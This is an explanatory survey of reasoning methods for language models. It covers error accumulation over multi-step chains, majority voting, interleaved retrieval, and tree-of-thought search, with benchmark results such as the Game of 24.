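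In Saparov and He's five-step problems with made-up categories, 93% of the steps that InstructGPT wrote were valid. When a proof failed, it usually first left the right path with a valid but useless step. The longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Worked examples that backed out of dead ends didn't solve the problem, which is one reason to use a separate search procedure for backtracking, as tree-of-thought does.

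The most common mistake depends on where the facts come from. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, read 50 of PaLM's chain-of-thought answers to HotpotQA questions that had been marked wrong. PaLM had answered from memory. Of these answers, 56% contained invented facts or reasoning and 16% contained faulty reasoning. The rest were right but didn't match the reference wording.

Yadav and colleagues gave six reasoning models the documents and labelled their 1,080 answers by hand. Unnecessary hops were the most common failure, and they did more damage when they came before or between the necessary hops than after them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output made exactly the right hops in 53% of its chains on two-hop questions, 16% on three-hop questions and 9% on four-hop questions. On four-hop questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains went off track early.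 The four-hop figures are all close to multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from about eleven questions per model and are very rough.

### How errors add up

*MuSiQue*'s calculation for four steps extends to chains of any length. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects one, the probability that all n steps are right is

P(all n right) = 0.95ⁿ

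If each step has an independent 5% chance of error, a ten-step chain is error-free about 60% of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36%. If the model repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to 0.05 × (1 − c).

| Share of errors repaired | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| Half | 78% | 60% |
| Four fifths | 90% | 82% |

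Some critics apply the same formula to tokens. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 100-token answer would be entirely right only 37% of the time, and a much longer one almost never. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy to predict and the argument depends on only a few. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If only nine of the 100 tokens could go wrong, the same 1% error rate would make the answer entirely right 91% of the time. That figure is too high, since the decisive tokens presumably also have the highest error rates. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results and haven't fitted it to a benchmark, but they make a good case for counting decisions instead of tokens.

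Most evidence that models repair errors comes from experiments that insert mistakes, like the one by Lanham and colleagues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the model ignores the mistake and gets the right answer anyway, corrects it openly, or carries it through to a wrong answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested corrected some inserted errors unprompted, including models without special training in reasoning, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowered the accuracy of most open reasoning models by 3.7% to 11.4%, but did not lower Qwen3-235B's.

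These losses are much smaller than the formula without correction predicts, because in that formula one wrong step always ruins the answer. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that an error inserted late in a chain did more harm than the same error inserted early, perhaps because the model had less text left in which to notice it.

Errors that researchers insert into a chain are probably easier for a model to catch than its own. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses errors such as 3 + 4 = 6, which contradict facts the model can recall. GPT-3's claim about Queen Hyojeong's husband presumably contradicted nothing it could recall, so rereading the chain wouldn't have helped. According to earlier research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asking a model to review its finished answer doesn't work reliably without outside feedback.

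Lower accuracy on longer chains does not by itself show that errors accumulate. *Law And Order* (2026) found that errors in tax calculations were concentrated in the longer ones and took this as consistent with accumulation. But long calculations also tend to belong to complicated cases, which may be harder at every step.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows that average accuracy among unfinished chains can fall even while the chains still running improve. In two small reasoning models, the average fell after about 2,000 tokens, although the chains still running improved between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20 in the larger. The average fell because the chains that finished early, and so dropped out of the group, were more often right.

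### Recent measurements on four-hop questions

A benchmark that records the answer to every step can distinguish errors that accumulate along a chain from errors caused by hard steps. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions with the answer to each step recorded, and every question includes at least one step of mathematics. One asks which party in the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a three-member committee from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, there are 35 possible committees, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

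When models answered all four single questions correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right by answering directly. Chain-of-thought added 21.9 points, but they still got nearly one in five wrong, despite having shown that they knew every fact. When they got three of the four single questions wrong, chain-of-thought made no difference.

Gu and colleagues also tested each step both with the correct earlier answers supplied and with the model's own. When models answered directly, the error rate at the fourth step was 33.0% using their own earlier answers, 4.7 points higher than with the correct ones. Inherited mistakes therefore account for only about a seventh of the errors at that step. The rest occur because the last step is harder, even when the earlier answers are correct. Chain-of-thought lowered the error rate at every step, but mistakes still accumulated along the chain.

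The step scores can also be used to check the formula for independent errors. Using chain-of-thought and given correct earlier answers, GPT-5.4 got the four steps right 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time. Multiplying these gives 66%, and the model scored 70.8% on the full questions. The same calculation gives 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 73.1%. For chains this short, the formula underestimates accuracy only slightly, and lucky guesses among the four options could account for the difference.

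Here too, some of the "direct" answers probably contained written reasoning. When asked for a direct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, tested whether models can follow a chain through documents that contain tempting alternatives. They took questions from MuSiQue, replaced the intermediate and final answers with invented ones, and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. Without those paragraphs, the two models they checked never gave an exact answer, so the models could not rely on memory. They then added one false trail per hop, each leaving the correct chain at a different point. For a question about the county where a racing driver was born, a false trail might lead to the town where he trained and then to that town's county.

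Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100, fell from 52.8 on two-hop questions to 49.5 on three-hop and 36.1 on four-hop questions. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of the false trails, because even the two-hop questions contain two of them, and the four-hop questions have both a longer chain and more trails.

A separate comparison isolates the effects of invented answers and false trails. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0 when it received only the original supporting paragraphs, 62.0 when the paragraphs contained invented answers, and 57.3 when false trails were added as well. The invented answers lowered its score by 12 points, and the false trails lowered it by less than 5 more. Answering from a text that conflicts with stored facts seems to have been harder for this model than ignoring irrelevant paragraphs, although the rewriting may also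 have made the texts harder to read.

### Taking a vote

One remedy is to let the model solve the problem several times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each question, choosing tokens with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. They expected correct chains to agree more often than wrong ones, because different mistakes usually lead to different answers.

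Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some question and produces five independent chains. If all the wrong chains give the same wrong answer, the vote succeeds only if at least three chains are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If every wrong chain gives a different answer, two right ones are enough to win, and the probability rises to about 91%. Voting can then work even for a model that is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose errors rarely agree. If the errors all agreed, a vote among five chains would lower its success rate to about 16%.

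Self-consistency raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but added only 6.3 points on StrategyQA and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues raised the same model's score from 29.4% to 33.4% by taking the majority answer from 21 chains.

Mathematics probably gains more from voting because slips in calculation vary from one attempt to the next. If the model has stored the wrong husband for Queen Hyojeong, most of its chains will name him, and the majority answer will be wrong. The calculation above also treats 60% as the chance of success on each question. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and always fails on the others has the same average accuracy but gains nothing from voting.

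Voting needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work directly for essays. It also multiplies the computation by the number of chains. It doesn't fix wrong turns either, since Saparov and He found the same difficulty with planning when they used self-consistency.

### Looking up facts between steps

A model that lacks a fact can get it from a search engine, as in self-ask, but one search is often not enough for a multi-step question. Khot and colleagues use the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, doesn't give the country. A solver first has to find out that Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides.

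Their method, IRCoT, alternates between writing and searching:

1. Search Wikipedia paragraphs using the question.
2. Let the model write one sentence of its chain, based on the question, the paragraphs and the sentences so far.
3. Search again using that sentence, and add the new paragraphs to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences.

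The model then starts over and answers the question from the collected paragraphs. Compared with a single search, this raised GPT-3's F1 score by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on Ho and colleagues' dataset and 7.1 on MuSiQue. It did not improve the score on a fourth dataset, IIRC, probably because GPT-3 already knew many of the facts. In a hand check of 40 questions per dataset, the number of chains with a factual error fell by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on Ho and colleagues' dataset. With IRCoT, GPT-3 also correctly identified Queen Hyojeong's husband and father-in-law.

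ReAct gives the model more control by letting it act between thoughts. The model writes a thought, then an action, such as searching Wikipedia for a name or looking for a word on the page, and receives the result before writing its next thought. In Yao and colleagues' sample of 50 failures, none came from invented facts, but 47% came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. ReAct scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, slightly below the 29.4% for ordinary chain-of-thought.

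The two remedies worked better together. When ReAct found no answer within seven steps, Yao and colleagues fell back on a vote among chains written from memory, and the score rose to 35.1%. They also tried the reverse, starting with the vote and searching only when no answer won at least half of it, and got 34.2%. Here, disagreement among the chains served as a sign that the model might not know the facts.

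These systems learned to search from a handful of examples in the prompt. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to search, according to *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), which distinguishes searches for a bridge entity from searches for the final evidence. Most of this training rewards only the final answer and needs thousands of attempts per weight update. Such a reward doesn't identify which search went wrong, and it reinforces lucky guesses made after useless searches.

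Better search can't remove every error, because the model still has to choose among the documents it finds and combine them. In CRiT-QA, the prompt always contained the paragraphs needed for the answer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models tested, gave exactly the expected answer to only 44% of the questions.

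## Tree-of-thought: searching over alternative steps

A model that writes one chain-of-thought builds on each step as soon as it has written it, even if another step would have been better. Voting over many chains doesn't change this, because each chain is still written independently from start to finish. In tree-of-thought, the model generates several candidates for the next step at each stage and evaluates the partial solution that each would produce. A search program then selects which partial solutions to extend and which to drop.

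*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took its idea from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who began describing problem solving as a search through a tree in the 1950s. The tree starts from the problem. Every other point is a partial solution, and each branch is a step that turns one partial solution into another.

### The four parts of the method

Users of the method must decide how much text counts as one step, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought can be a line of arithmetic in a number puzzle, a word in a crossword, or a short plan in a writing task. It should be small enough for the model to produce several promising versions and big enough for it to judge whether a version helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently in one go.

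A generator produces candidates for the next thought. Running the same prompt several times works well for something like a paragraph, because the samples will differ. Separate samples of a line of arithmetic would often be identical, so in that case the generator prompts the model to list different candidates in one response.

An evaluator, usually the same model with a different prompt, then judges the partial solutions. It can score each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". To do this, the model may try a few continuations or spot an obstacle, such as 1, 2 and 3 being too small to make 24. When a quality such as the coherence of a plan is hard to score in isolation, the model can instead compare the candidates and vote for the best. Earlier search programs needed rules written by people, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or an evaluator trained for the task,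 as in the Go program AlphaGo.

The remaining part is the search algorithm, an ordinary program that calls the model. Breadth-first search extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best b of them at each level:

1. Start with the problem as the only partial solution.
2. For each partial solution kept so far, have the model generate up to k next thoughts, and add each thought to its own copy.
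3. Have the model evaluate all the extended partial solutions.
4. Keep the b partial solutions with the best scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions have the planned number of thoughts.
6. Have the model write its final answer from the best one.

When b and k are both 1, the procedure amounts to ordinary chain-of-thought. Depth-first search instead follows the most promising partial solution until it reaches an answer or the score drops to a set threshold. It then backtracks, returning to the previous partial solution and trying the next candidate.

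Also in May 2023, *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) independently described a similar system under the same name. GPT-3.5 filled in small Sudoku grids a few cells at a time, and a program checked them against the rules. The system backtracked when a grid broke a rule or when it had explored more than five continuations without success. It solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles, while prompts with worked examples solved only about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles. Long suspects that the system missed one 4×4 puzzle because the program controlling the search couldn't tell whether a partly filled grid could still be completed.

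### The Game of 24, step by step

The best-known test of the method is the Game of 24, the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A thought is one equation that combines two of the remaining numbers, so every solution takes three thoughts. The table shows this solution and two dead ends, with the verdicts an accurate evaluator would give.

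| Step | Candidate | Numbers left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | maybe |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible |
| 3, after 10 − 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | solved |

Starting with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, and no combination of these gets closer to 24 than 16.9. A chain that starts this way therefore cannot reach 24 unless the model goes back. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first equation.

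The whole tree for one game is small. There are up to 36 first moves, 18 second moves after each and 6 third moves after each of those, or 3,888 complete sequences. A simple program can try them all, so the game is useful only as a test of whether a language model can search. Breadth-first search with b = 5 would examine at most 36 + 5 × 18 + 5 × 6 = 156 partial solutions, even if the generator proposed every possible move. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculated that a pruning method from classical planning could remove 88.2% of the tree's partial solutions on average.

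### What GPT-4 gained in 2023

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a puzzle website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000. The evaluator judged each partial solution three times.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, each after learning that the answer was wrong | 27% |
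| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 5 | 74% |

The fairest comparison is with the best of 100 chains, which counts a game as solved if any of the 100 is right. On many tasks this standard would be unrealistic, because nobody could tell which chain was right. Here a program can check an equation instantly, so repeated sampling could solve 49% of games in practice, and tree-of-thought still did much better.

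A search that keeps five partial solutions can misjudge some of them and still solve the game. As a rough estimate, if each of the three steps were equally likely to keep a solvable position, a success rate of 45% would mean about 77% per step (0.77³ ≈ 0.45), compared with about 90% at b = 5 (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

Writing those trees took about 5,500 tokens per game, compared with 6,700 for 100 chains, yet the reported cost was $0.74 for the tree and $0.47 for the chains. At the prices that match the paper's other costs, about 6 cents per thousand tokens written and 3 cents per thousand read, the tree should have cost about $0.37, so either the token count or the cost is probably off by a factor of two. In any case, a tree costs far more than a single chain, which took about 67 tokens. According to Yao and colleagues, tree-of-thought generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought. Davidson,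 Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that tree-of-thought makes running a model about 100 times as expensive, compared with ten times for chain-of-thought.

To find out which part of the method matters most, Yao and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 take over one or both of GPT-4's roles.

| | GPT-3.5 evaluates | GPT-4 evaluates |
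|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 generates | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 generates | 64% | 74% |

Replacing the generator lowered the score by 43 points, compared with only 10 for the evaluator, so the quality of the proposed equations was the main limit in this game.

The 5×5 crosswords needed a deeper tree, with up to ten words to fill in. Depth-first search added one word at a time and pruned a partial grid if the model judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles (20%), while chain-of-thought got 15.6% of the words right and solved 1% of the puzzles. The share of correct words fell to 41.5% without pruning and to 20% without backtracking.

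The evaluator also made mistakes because it lacked knowledge. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling, so the search could prune a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, the search found solutions to three puzzles that it had missed with pruning on. The search also sometimes chose the wrong final grid, and picking the best one it had visited would have solved seven puzzles instead of four.

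In the writing task, GPT-4 had to produce four coherent paragraphs that each ended with a given random sentence. It wrote five plans and voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 rated the results 7.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.93 for chain-of-thought. Some of the researchers compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred tree-of-thought in 41 cases and chain-of-thought in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. But passages written directly and then repeatedly revised scored 7.67, so the gain in this task didn't require a tree.

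Tree-of-thought did worse in a later test on the Game of 24. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a study in which it solved 41% of 100 random games with GPT-4. The lower score is surprising because random games should be easier on average than numbers 901 to 1,000 of 1,362. The earlier 74% may depend a lot on the prompts and the version of the model.

Other researchers changed the search itself. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) describes a search that chooses at each point whether to continue, go back or try a new thought, and reports 89.4% on the 2023 games. That score isn't possible on exactly 100 games, so the set must have differed slightly. The evaluator was also a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. A game could take up to an hour, though most took less than ten minutes. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than tree-of-thought needed in its tests.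 In *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a method that works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24 solved every game, while an earlier method that grows several trees solved 93.7%.

### Reasoning models play without a tree

GPT-4 scored 4% with chain-of-thought in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave newer models 50 solvable games of 24 and 50 unsolvable ones, with no outside search procedure.

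| Model | Solvable games solved | Impossible games recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 14% | 50% |

These games were random rather than ranked by difficulty, so the 98% isn't directly comparable with the 74% from 2023. Still, a model that solves nearly every game in a single response has little to gain from external tree search. GPT-5.1 probably scored low because of its effort setting. OpenAI's higher settings allow much more reasoning, but Peng and colleagues didn't test them.

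The impossible games are a harder test of search, because a model can only establish that there is no solution by ruling out every alternative. Qwen3-4B solved most of the solvable games but rarely recognised an impossible one, which would be expected if it tried likely combinations without checking the rest. Peng and colleagues then trained it on both kinds of problem, rewarding it for correctly declaring a problem unsolvable. After training, it solved 94.5% of the solvable games and recognised 99% of the impossible ones.

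Six months earlier, in June 2025, Rahman and Mishra (*A Fragile Number Sense*, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 two sets of 25 games, the second harder than the first, and told them not to use code. The models had trouble searching efficiently. Their results may differ from Peng and colleagues' partly because each prompt contained 25 games, so a model had to divide its effort among them. In an earlier round, five older models, including OpenAI's o1, had also struggled with the game, although each scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic. Rahman and Mishra concluded that the models' difficulty was with searching.

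### When a tree is worth its cost

Search is useful only if the solver has a real choice of steps and partial solutions are easier to judge than to find. The Game of 24 meets both conditions because it offers many possible moves, and once two numbers are left, all six results are easy to check. In the crosswords, if a few letters fit no word, an earlier answer must be wrong.

The evaluator needs to be more accurate when good steps are rare. Suppose 4 of the 36 first moves in a game can lead to 24, and the evaluator judges each move correctly 90% of the time. On average, it will approve 3.6 of the good moves and 3.2 of the 32 bad ones, so about half of those it approves are good. If it is right only 70% of the time, it will approve 2.8 good moves and 9.6 bad ones on average, so fewer than a quarter are good.

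Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how evaluator accuracy affects performance on two more practical tasks. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, turned English questions into database queries and wrote short programs to solve GSM8K problems. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete programs and the evaluator picks the best.

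The first experiments used an artificial evaluator that had access to the right answer but reversed its score in a chosen share of cases. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate. At 90% accuracy, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking.

They then measured how often real models scored a correct program higher than a wrong one, which guessing would do half the time. Spider and Bird are the two sets of database questions.

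| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the result of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

On the database questions, showing GPT-3.5 the results of running each program helped more than replacing it with GPT-4. But tree search wasn't worthwhile even with good evaluators. With CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned as an evaluator and shown the results of running each program, tree search answered 67.5% of the Spider questions correctly and re-ranking answered 70.3%. On Bird, the scores were 21.7% and 23.7%, and tree search took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking.

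When the evaluator gave a wrong partial program a high score, the search tended to keep building on it and explore little else. Evaluator errors caused at least half of the cases where re-ranking got a question right and tree search got it wrong. In the rest, the search stopped before finding a correct program.

The 90% threshold may not hold generally, because it comes from one small generator and models have become much better at judging code since 2023. It also seems to conflict with the Game of 24 results, where a weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by only 10 points. The search methods may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues always extended the single highest-scoring partial program, whereas Yao and colleagues kept five partial solutions at each step. Half-written queries are also hard to judge. The models struggled with partial programs in preliminary tests, so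 Chen and colleagues had the generator finish each one before the evaluator scored it, which is the main reason the search was so slow.

Chains of facts offer much less to search over. After "the singer of 'Superstition'", the only useful step is to name the singer. A generator could propose Stevie Wonder, Michael Jackson and Marvin Gaye, but choosing between them reliably requires knowing who sings the song. If one model both generates and evaluates the names, the same missing or wrong fact is likely to cause errors in both steps. A tree could help if the model recognises the right name more reliably than it produces it, but searching can't supply a fact the model lacks.

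Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 StrategyQA questions, and it scored 82% with chain-of-thought and 83% with tree-of-thought. They attribute the lack of improvement to missing knowledge. On 100 GSM8K problems, it scored 86% with chain-of-thought and 90% with tree-of-thought. Differences of one and four questions out of 100 could easily be chance.

Tree search may help more when a system has to look up facts, because it must then choose which queries to send and which documents to follow. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites work that applies tree search to answering questions from retrieved documents.

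### Searching within a single chain

Tree-of-thought keeps the search outside the model, in a program that decides what the model sees at each call. A model can also write out the whole search as one text, including the dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The text records these attempts:

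1. 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 3 and 10. They give 13 or 7, so the search returns to the start.
2. 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 5 and 6. They give 11 or 1, so it returns to the start again.
3. 2 + 3 = 5 leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a model can learn to search from such texts. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 puzzles of this kind, each with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100. One version was trained only on the shortest correct solution to each puzzle. The other was trained on the full record of a search for each puzzle by one of 12 simple programs, and only about 57% of these searches succeeded. Although it was trained on far fewer correct solutions, the second version solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the first.

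The network did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from, but it had a harder job. It had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, while the programs could rely on exact calculations. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further with rewards for correct solutions. The improved versions solved 36% of the puzzles that the original programs had failed to solve, so they were doing more than copying the programs.

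Writing the search as one text, rather than in separate calls, keeps every earlier attempt in the model's context, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. But the text grows with the search. Gandhi and colleagues limited their problems to four numbers because a search with five could take 60,000 tokens, too long for the model to process.

Their network learned to backtrack from examples that contained backtracking. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards a long chain that ends in the right answer even if it includes several false starts.

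Models that search more seem to do better. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from the written reasoning of models that played against each other in a tournament. Models with larger trees won more often, overall and within model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The paper calls this causal evidence for the value of search, since the model's weights were the same in both settings. But higher effort also gives a model more tokens for other work, such as checking its moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger tree.

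*TSLM* (2026) instead trained a model to write a branching search directly, as a single sequence. The model solved every Game of 24 problem in its test, while a comparison method solved 17%. On 20 × 20 grid puzzles, larger than any it had trained on, it solved 91.5%, while tree-of-thought solved 42.7%. The comparison favours the trained model, because tree-of-thought needs no training on the task.

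### Searching over complete answers

Because models now write long chains of thought, using an external program to search over single lines of reasoning has become less useful. Some newer methods instead treat a complete answer as one step in the search. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to programming, where software can run and score an answer.

A model can use more computation on such a problem in two simple ways. It can write many separate answers, which form a tree with many branches but only one level, or it can keep revising one answer, which forms a single long branch. The first method doesn't use the results of the tests on earlier attempts, and the second may get stuck on a poor first idea.

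The method of Misaki and colleagues, called AB-MCTS, chooses between the two at every point. It builds on Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms that concentrate on branches that have scored well so far but still try others from time to time. Standard versions for language models allow a fixed number of branches at each point. AB-MCTS removes this limit, because a language model can always write one more different answer:

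1. Start at the problem and compare the option of writing a new answer with the option of continuing from each existing one.
2. For every option, draw a plausible score at random from the estimates based on earlier results, and follow the option with the highest draw.
3. Repeat this choice at each answer along the way until the search selects a new attempt or reaches an answer that nobody has revised yet.
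4. Have the model write the new answer or revision, score it between 0 and 1, and update the estimates for the answers that led to it.

Suppose three programs pass 20%, 30% and 80% of the available tests. The search will probably revise the third. If several revisions also stay near 80%, the estimate for that branch becomes more certain, and the search becomes more likely to try a new approach if one could still score higher. An option with few results has a wide range of plausible scores, so its random draw is sometimes the highest even if its average is lower.

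Misaki and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on programming contests and machine-learning tasks. With the same amount of computation, it consistently did better than generating separate answers or using standard Monte Carlo tree search.

These tasks come with an outside evaluator, so the model doesn't have to judge its own work as it did in the Game of 24, but the evaluator is still imperfect. In a programming contest, the search can usually use only some of the tests, and a program that passes them may fail the hidden ones that decide the result.
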